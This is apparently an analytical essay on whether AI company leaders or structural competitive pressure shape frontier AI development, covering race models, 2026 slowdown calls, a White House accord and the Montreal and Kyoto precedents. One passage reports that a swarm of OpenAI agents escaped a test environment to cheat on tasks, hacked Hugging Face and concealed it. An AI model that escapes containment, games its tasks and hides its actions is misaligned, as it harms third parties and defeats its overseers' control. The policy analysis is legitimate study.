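The need for computing power explains more of the similarity than any other factor. It drove OpenAI's restructurings in 2019 and 2025 and led Anthropic to turn to cloud and chip companies. It also fits DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014, which gave a small research company access to far more computers. This need is a constraint, but any large source of money can meet it. Google, Meta and Alibaba can pay from their other businesses, and DeepSeek started with a hedge fund's profits.

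The constraint also leaves some freedom over timing. Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. Altman still ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work left to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Competition for staff pushed in the same direction. OpenAI said it created its capped-profit company partly to offer employees "startup-like equity". A nonprofit can pay good salaries, but it can't give a researcher shares that might be worth millions. Shares also give the staff a reason to want the company to grow, as OpenAI's board found when most employees threatened to quit after it fired Sam Altman in 2023. Newer companies face the same pressure. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, which he had co-founded, for Meta in 2025, and two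 co-founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Imitation is easiest to see in details that companies could have designed in many ways. Anthropic's share classes borrow ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation, it pointed out that many others used this form and that the change would let it raise money on the same terms as its competitors.

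In other cases, imitation is hard to separate from a shared need. Anthropic disclosed on 1 June 2026 that it was preparing to list its shares, and OpenAI announced a week later that it had filed its own paperwork. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the two companies and SpaceX as racing to Wall Street. One may have followed another, or all three may have wanted a lot of money when investors were keen to provide it, and they would probably have behaved the same way in either case.

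Regulation explains less, at least in the early years. Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* in 2024 that much of the decision-making was up to the people at the companies rather than determined by regulation. Safety frameworks are the exception. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in 2023, before anyone required them to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded Google, Meta, xAI and others to promise frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, and xAI published a draft. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to have one. In 2023 a framework was a sign of what a company's leaders cared about, but now it is mostly a sign that the company obeys the law. Some of the promises in these frameworks later changed.

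### Do leaders explain what stayed different?

Governance is where founders seem to have made the most difference. No investor needed Anthropic to have a trust, and most companies manage without one. OpenAI's Foundation has control today because the founders chose a nonprofit in 2015, and that choice later gave two attorneys general a reason to intervene. This is the kind of path dependence Gilbert had in mind. DeepMind's founders also wanted independence, but what they wanted mattered much less once they had sold the company. They negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure, and Google turned them down in 2021.

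These differences could still prove mostly formal. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors felt legally bound to accept Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. Because this legal form lets directors act differently, it matters more who they are than it would in an ordinary company.

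The clearest case so far of a company's unusual structure being used against its chief executive is OpenAI's in November 2023. The structure let the board dismiss Altman, but it didn't prevent his return.

Differences between leaders explain openness less well. OpenAI has changed its policy twice under Altman, who has helped to lead it since 2015. It encouraged publication at first, but in 2023 it withheld even basic facts about how it built GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 it released some open-weight models again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their best models closed, though their leaders are quite different.

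A company's source of income is a better guide to whether it releases its models openly. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving models away, and it benefited when outsiders built on Llama. For Chinese developers, open weights are a way to win users abroad who might hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company. A company that earns its money by selling access to its best model can't easily give that model away. But income doesn't fully explain the choice, because Google also has advertising revenue and kept its main models closed. Zuckerberg was personally committed to open release for years, and someone else in his position might well have chosen Google's policy.

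It is also hard to tell how much the founders' values explain the companies' advertising policies. OpenAI ran an ad pilot that was soon bringing in more than $100 million a year, while Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. But OpenAI had over 900 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing, and Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, so the promise cost Anthropic much less than it would have cost OpenAI. We can learn much about a company's leaders only from policies that are expensive for the company to keep.

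### How much can nine companies show?

Five of the nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI itself, have roots in the OpenAI nonprofit, so the nine aren't separate experiments. Musk co-chaired OpenAI before he founded xAI. Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, voted to dismiss Altman and then co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, who was interim chief executive for a weekend after the dismissal, founded Thinking Machines. John Schulman, a founding member of OpenAI, has also worked at Anthropic and Thinking Machines. Most of the American companies are within an hour or so of San Francisco, and their staff read the same papers and share many of the same beliefs about what AI needs.

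A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If each pair among *n* companies has a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Nobody has measured *r* here. But if it were 0.1, nine companies would be worth five independent cases, and if it were 0.5, they would be worth fewer than two.

The Chinese companies are therefore more informative than their number suggests, although they too learned from American research. Like the others, they sell model access and chatbots, so these products are less likely to have come from a San Francisco fashion. They differ most on open weights, so keeping the best models closed looks more like a local outcome than a general one.

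People who founded two companies provide another check, because the founder stays roughly the same while the circumstances change. Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2023, when everyone in the field knew what a large model cost, he started xAI as a for-profit public benefit corporation, and by May 2024 it had given up its public benefit status. His views may have changed too, but by 2018 he had already concluded that OpenAI needed investors.

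Companies that fail or disappear also distort the comparison. Suppose that ten laboratories sell products and ten refuse to, and that after five years eight of the first group are still training large models but only one of the second. An observer who saw that eight of the nine remaining laboratories were commercial might conclude that commercial pressure had changed their leaders' minds, even though no leader's mind had changed. This selection effect would still support the view that the industry's course doesn't depend on its leaders, but it would not be evidence that any particular leader had to give in. Something like this happened in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection and Amazon did much the same with Adept. Inflection and Adept had both set out to build leading models of their own.

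The table includes only frontier developers, and any list of the companies with the most capable models will consist mostly of companies that found a way to pay for them. It leaves out the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle that has published the weights, training data and code of its language models, much as OpenAI once meant to do. The institute's models are smaller than the leading ones, largely because it has less money.

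## Can AI leaders who want to slow down do so?

In a race model, developers trade safety for speed because the fastest one wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses such a model to work out how careful the front-runner can be and still win, which depends partly on how much its closest rival minds losing.

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

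Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the front-runner is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ, so its own chance of success would be at most *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the front-runner succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. It will therefore stay behind as long as

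*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The most safety that the front-runner can choose without tempting its rival is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With the same lead and *e* = 0.2, safety is 0.5. The runner-up then gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by staying behind and at most 0.4 by overtaking, so it has no reason to try.

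Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but only the runner-up's *e* appears in the inequality. A front-runner that stops caring about victory is therefore no freer to be careful if its rival still cares. If it takes more care than Δ/*e* and the rival overtakes it, it can retake the lead by giving up a little safety. This looks like the responsible thing to do, since it would still be more careful than the rival. The rival then cuts its own safety further, and the cycle repeats until the front-runner's safety falls to Δ/*e*. Careful AI companies give much the same reason for staying at the frontier. Each step of the reasoning is sound in the model, but with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the result is a 90% chance of disaster.

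Since *e* is an attitude toward losing, leaders can affect the outcome in this model. Replacing a runner-up who can't bear to lose with one who wouldn't much mind raises the front-runner's safety from 0.1 to 0.5, with everyone's capability unchanged. But a chief executive may act as though her *e* were high, whatever she feels, if a rival's victory would ruin her investors or if her government treats second place as defeat.

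### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ = 1, the largest possible lead in capability is worth as much as abandoning every precaution. For that case, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
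| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every case in the table becomes more dangerous with more enmity or more teams. When µ is larger and teams know only their own capability, however, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be a team capable enough to win while being careful. Ignorance of capabilities is always safest, because a team that doesn't know it is close behind has less reason to gamble on catching up. This is a problem for monitoring a slowdown, because monitors who publish what they find also tell each company how close its rivals are.

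Later models change the result by changing the consequences of carelessness. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single decision with a race of many rounds, in which unsafe teams move faster but risk a setback of their own. When a team can win quickly, those that ignore safety come out ahead. But teams' interests conflict with society's only for some combinations of risk and timing. If a careless team is likely enough to ruin its own chances, selfish teams will be careful without any regulation. So it matters a good deal whether AI companies expect one decisive victory or a long series of products, any of which could get them sued.

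### Promises to stand aside or stop

To avoid a race, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Teams can't withdraw in the race model, but its payoffs suggest how much a team could gain by withdrawing. If two teams with *e* = 0.2 and a gap of 0.1 both race, the runner-up gets 0.4. If the runner-up withdraws, the front-runner has no competitor and can choose complete safety, which gives the runner-up 0.8. If there is also a third team 0.15 behind the front-runner, safety rises only to 0.75, and the team that withdrew gets 0.6. A runner-up with *e* = 1 gains nothing by withdrawing, because it gets 0 whether its rival succeeds or causes a disaster.

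OpenAI made itself the judge of whether a rival's values were compatible and whether AGI was near. Given its founding purpose, Anthropic would seem an obvious example of a rival with compatible values, but OpenAI has kept competing with it.

Anthropic made a different promise in its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would stop training more capable models if their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional form of that promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also cited the slow progress of regulation. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still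 said it would delay development if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

A company that will wait only while it is ahead behaves much like the front-runner in the model, where a larger Δ allows more safety. The same people ran Anthropic in 2023 and 2026, so a change of leader can't explain the change of policy, and Anthropic itself cited competition. This is fairly good evidence of structural pressure, although companies that want to drop a burdensome promise also have a strong incentive to blame their rivals. Anthropic could have kept the promise and accepted the consequences, but because it never had to pause, nobody knows how serious they would have been.

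### Rivals call for a slowdown

Seven months later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive publicly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer.

His rivals agreed unusually quickly. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, Sam Altman about ninety minutes later, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, that evening. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

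In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes the change of mood largely to events that summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment to cheat on their tasks, hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and concealed what they were doing. Anthropic had reported that users tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If these events moved all four leaders at once, their agreement may be partly structural, since different people in the same jobs might have reacted to the same news in the same way.

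None of the four offered to stop alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops and could check its safety practices from inside. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, and that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. But Amodei wanted the leading companies to coordinate any limits on speed, with help from democratic governments.

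He also described several agreements that democracies might reach with China and other authoritarian states. The easiest would ban a few clearly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require testing models before release, possibly under a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves.

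Amodei thought that until China agreed to slow down, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. This lead is the race model's Δ, with countries in place of companies. But he thought going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would do little strategic harm, which implies that either the American lead is comfortable or a modest slowdown would use up little of it.

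### Would assurance be enough?

Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, each company would do better by racing even if it were certain the other would slow down, so assurance wouldn't change its choice.

Suppose that each of two companies values a world in which both slow down at 3 and one in which both race at 1, and that a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and only some penalty or reward from outside will change anyone's behaviour. If racing alone is worth 2, each company would rather slow down together than win alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* then expects 3*p*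 from slowing down and

2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

from racing. It should slow down if *p* is above one half.

In an assurance game, evaluators working in a rival's office could be enough, because they make it easier to believe that the rival is keeping its word. But *p* has to be the probability that every competitor who could spoil the result slows down. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is too low. Leaders who all sincerely want a slowdown can therefore all keep racing, because each expects somebody else to defect.

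The statements of 12 September suggest that the leaders see themselves in an assurance game, but they are weak evidence because making a statement requires little sacrifice. David Sacks, a former Trump official, wrote that same night that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, their appeal was just another attempt to capture the regulators or influence the election. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may well favor a slowdown that preserves its lead. Karpf concluded that somebody else should set the pace, and that conclusion does not depend on Amodei being insincere.

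The stock market gave the leaders another reason to hesitate. Martin reports that AI shares fell in the days after the statements, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to list at valuations above a trillion dollars. But Altman had already put off OpenAI's listing, so at least one leader was willing to disappoint investors by delaying.

### The White House accord

Governments were supposed to provide the assurance. On 29 September President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and later that day he met the companies' leaders at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Musk and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with him.

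The signatories agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. These measures monitor what models do, but none of them restricts how fast a company may build the next one. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it, and Congress was at an impasse over legislation. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they had agreed to. Amodei, who was there to sign, said that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

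Trump also said that the competition with China would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". In the race model, this means an *e* of nearly 1. The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he didn't want much more cooperation than that, because America was leading. The model implies the opposite, since a large lead is what allows the front-runner to be careful.

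Trump could have responded by offering the companies an antitrust exemption, a licensing regime or a common limit on speed, and a different president might have done so. The companies' structure therefore depends partly on an agent outside the industry, as it did when two attorneys general changed the terms of OpenAI's restructuring. This matters for the RAAP argument because the race could continue whoever runs the AI companies and still depend on who runs the government.

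The administration supplemented the accord with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force soon told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December it met the signatories and agreed on dates with them (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to have met by the same day. As of early December, nobody knew whether the auditors would find anything or what would happen if they did.

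### What the companies did by December

The companies also acted on their own, with quite different effects on speed.

| Step | When | Effect on speed | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for outside evaluators | September | None directly | Each company |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Delays a release | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits on capability | November | None until companies adopt them | Each company |
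| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | November | Small | Anthropic |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | November | Moderate, if rivals don't use the time | Anthropic |

OpenAI made the first costly decision on 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Altman told an interviewer the next day that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. A leader evidently can hold back a product the company has already paid for. But OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month. It is hard to say how much of its research slowed down, if any did.

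Anthropic made its offer on 30 November. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that AI development is agent-agnostic, though a chief executive would be unlikely to say that his own choices don't matter. He proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses each principle in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

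Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the proposed law with what Anthropic will do without one. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Anthropic will wait 14 days. The gap is a rough measure of how much more Amodei thinks everyone should slow down than he is willing to alone. We would expect such a gap from a leader in an assurance game who doesn't yet trust the other players.

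Waiting 14 days to use each new model would slow a company's research by about 3% if a new model advances the frontier about every 45 days and each makes research 10% faster than the last. The 10% is an assumption. The 45 days is based on charts that Anthropic published in December, which include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the charts. At this rate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow research much more, because researchers would always be using a model one or two generations behind the company's newest.

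Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer close to worthless. He had earlier compared Amodei's policy to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, and he now changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total. This seems a fair criticism of the waits but a weaker one of the whole offer, because the six-week delay in pretraining is a considerably larger sacrifice for Anthropic.

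Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on news of its restraint. They had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. If commercial pressure makes restraint impossible, one would expect the shares to have fallen, as AI shares did in September. But the rise also fits Häggström's view, because investors may have concluded that the restraint was too slight to cost them money.

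### Measuring the pace

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic published on 5 November by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

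The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. More importantly, much of the evidence comes from before Amodei's essay or from the few weeks after it. A model that Anthropic finished in August can't show whether the company kept a promise it made in September, so METR's finding is best read as measuring the pace that worried the leaders.

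The finding is relevant to how long a slowdown would have to last. If AI accounts for most of the acceleration, each better model adds to the pressure on the people who might want to hold it back, because a company that doesn't use its best model for research falls behind one that does.

Outsiders still can't see all the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a practical example of the race model's problem with information. Rivals need to know each other's pace to trust an agreement, but the information that would reassure them could also help them catch up.

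In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company that sets a limit, measures itself against it and interprets the result has a lot of room to keep developing AI without breaking its commitments.

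OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some of this secrecy soon afterwards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to act as an assistant. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving Anthropic's own figures and saying he was eager to work on shared measures.

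The proposal is promising because companies can measure loss, and two rivals have now published their figures. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under a limit on loss while its models became much more capable. Limits on computing power can also miss capable models, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Companies under competitive pressure would probably find ways around a limit on any single measure fairly quickly.

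### How experts rate the pressure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. They gave "competitive dynamics", a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. This put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

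If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate fell to about 7%. That is a fall of more than half, compared with a little over two fifths for the other two risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with a high starting figure have more room to fall, but the other two risks started higher, so this can't explain the difference.

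The experts thought competitive pressure was dangerous but unusually easy to relieve. Their estimates are beliefs, not measured frequencies, and each expert may have imagined different countermeasures. When everyone on the panel picked their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Saeri and colleagues doubt that companies would relieve the pressure voluntarily, because a developer that slows down is left worse off while society gets the benefit. The 7% estimate is for a scenario in which governments act too.

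### Two readings of the autumn

Someone who thinks AI development is a RAAP could find plenty of support in these months. Four rival leaders asked for a slowdown, but new models kept coming out. The White House accord put no limit on the speed of development. Anthropic's chief executive argued hardest for restraint, yet by November the company had an unreleased model that was markedly more capable than any it sold. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which it tries to lead the industry and make rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that Anthropic has to race to set the example, which makes its rivals race harder too.

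The other reading is that the leaders had started to change the structure and needed more than eleven weeks to do it. Some of their companies had promised to let outsiders in and had published data they used to guard, and all of them had agreed to hire auditors. Companies can also copy each other's caution. Amodei says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing about it a few times. If he's right, he has found a way to turn competition for staff into pressure for safety, but the only evidence is his own account of a strategy he has an interest in defending.

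The second reading seems slightly too generous so far, because a single company could reverse each step that affected speed. But the first reading has a weakness too. The leaders didn't slow down much, but they also didn't get the coordinated limits they asked for, and both readings predict little slowing without such limits.

Anthropic's delay until January is a better test. If Google and OpenAI start large training runs in the meantime and Anthropic shortens its next delay in response, competitive pressure is outweighing its wish to slow down. If Google and OpenAI postpone their own runs, Anthropic has changed what its rivals can expect. Both conclusions assume that Anthropic chose to delay, so one would need to know whether the computers and data for its run were ready in November.

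Repeated measurements would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a baseline from September for how much of its research AI leads, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to change if companies coordinate. If METR or a similar organization took the same measurements at several companies in 2027, it could compare those whose leaders called for a slowdown with those whose leaders didn't. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed the accord but was not among the four leaders who spoke up on 12 September. If Meta slowed down as much as the others, that would suggest that the new rules caused the slowdown, whereas a slowdown only at the four leaders' companies would suggest that the leaders themselves caused it.

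The hardest evidence to get would come from a change of leader. An evaluator whom Amodei or Altman invited in may lose her position when he leaves, or when she first reports something that would cost the company a quarter's revenue. If she keeps it under a successor who never wanted her there, the founders will have changed more than how their own companies behave.

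## When has such a process been stopped or redirected?

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a reason to expect competitive processes to be hard to stop. Societies that use technology poorly tend to lose wars and markets to societies that use it better. Over time, military and economic competition therefore favours certain technologies, and the social arrangements that go with them, whatever people prefer. This process, which Dafoe calls military–economic adaptationism, selects among countries in the way Alchian described selection among firms.

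Japan's rulers, for example, restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, and for most of that time no foreign power punished them for it. American warships arrived in 1853, and within twenty years Japan had a new government and its first railway.

Dafoe limits this claim to certain conditions, and the one he stresses most is scale. Patterns that nobody chose show up when one compares whole societies over centuries, but a study of the engineers and buyers behind a single invention will find plenty of choice and accident. The mechanism also requires that those who adopt a technology gain an advantage over those who refuse it, large enough to matter in the period in question.

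### Technologies that people turned down

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that people hold back valuable technologies quite often. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, and countries reached that position without an explicit agreement. Small obstacles can also cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than most people think.

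Researchers at AI Impacts looked for cases in which someone gave up a large gain because of harm to others. Korzekwa (2023) estimates in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented the spraying and most of the research into it.

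This doesn't contradict Dafoe, because a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too, so a country that refuses to do so doesn't fall behind. Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it's hard to say who could have captured the gains. He expects AI companies to capture the value of their products more easily.

Nuclear power shows how restraint can sustain itself. Reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction in the United States, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged further construction, forming a control loop that worked against the technology. This loop may be weaker for AI, since a company can improve a model in its own data centres without selling it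 to anyone.

### The Montreal Protocol

Restraint is harder when a product is profitable. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A company that stopped making them would lose customers to its competitors, and a country that banned them would bear the full cost but get only part of the benefit.

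In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production and consumption of CFCs, and within a decade both had fallen by more than 80%. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed strict limits for years. Its chairman told US senators in early March 1988 that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

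DuPont changed course without changing its leader. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain this partly by the company's economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a market for newer, more lucrative chemicals. The treaty redirected the profit motive more than it suppressed it.

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. To see why this matters, suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 5, and that it gains only 1 from its own cuts. It won't act alone. Now suppose that treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 8*s*, where *s* is the members' share of the world market. Joining is worthwhile if

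1 + 8*s* > 5

or once the members make up more than half the market. Beyond that point, every new member gives the remaining outsiders another reason to join. The numbers are invented, but the real treaty could take effect only once countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Details of the rules had large effects too. According to an account published by ADST, which collects the recollections of American diplomats, the Europeans proposed to limit only production, and they exported about 40% of what they made. Europe could have met a cut of that size by ending its exports, without reducing its own use, while a country that used everything it made would have had to use about 40% less. The final treaty also limits consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports.

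Individuals mattered at the start. Ronald Reagan backed a strong treaty against the advice of some of his own officials, and Sunstein (2008) attributes much of its success to aggressive American diplomacy and to the American companies that led the search for substitutes. But the arrangement has survived every change of government since, and every country eventually signed the treaty (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to World Meteorological Organization figures reported in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (Wang, 2026).

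The pressure to use these chemicals hasn't disappeared. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances used as raw material for other products, and rising emissions from this use could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In 2018 scientists discovered that somebody was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down. That correction depended on measuring stations, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the world is losing some of them.

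The Montreal Protocol was also easier to achieve than it looks in hindsight. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States expected the treaty's benefits to its own citizens to far exceed the costs. When the most powerful participant would gain from restraint even if others cheated, there is little competitive pressure to overcome.

### Why Kyoto failed

Ten years later, many of the same governments tried to limit greenhouse gases through the Kyoto Protocol. Nearly every part of a modern economy burned fossil fuels, and nothing could quickly replace them. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) contrasts this with ozone, where the few firms that made the harmful chemicals also had the substitutes.

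The American response to the Kyoto Protocol comes close to a substitution test, because the United States stayed out under two presidents with quite different views on climate policy. In July 1997, before the negotiators had finished, the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it. George W. Bush then rejected it outright.

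Countries that joined the Kyoto Protocol could ignore their targets. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) observes that Britain and Australia met theirs with little effort and a lot of luck, while Canada and New Zealand let emissions rise and suffered no consequences. Canada withdrew in 2011 under a prime minister who had always disliked the treaty, but its emissions had already risen well above the target under the party that ratified it.

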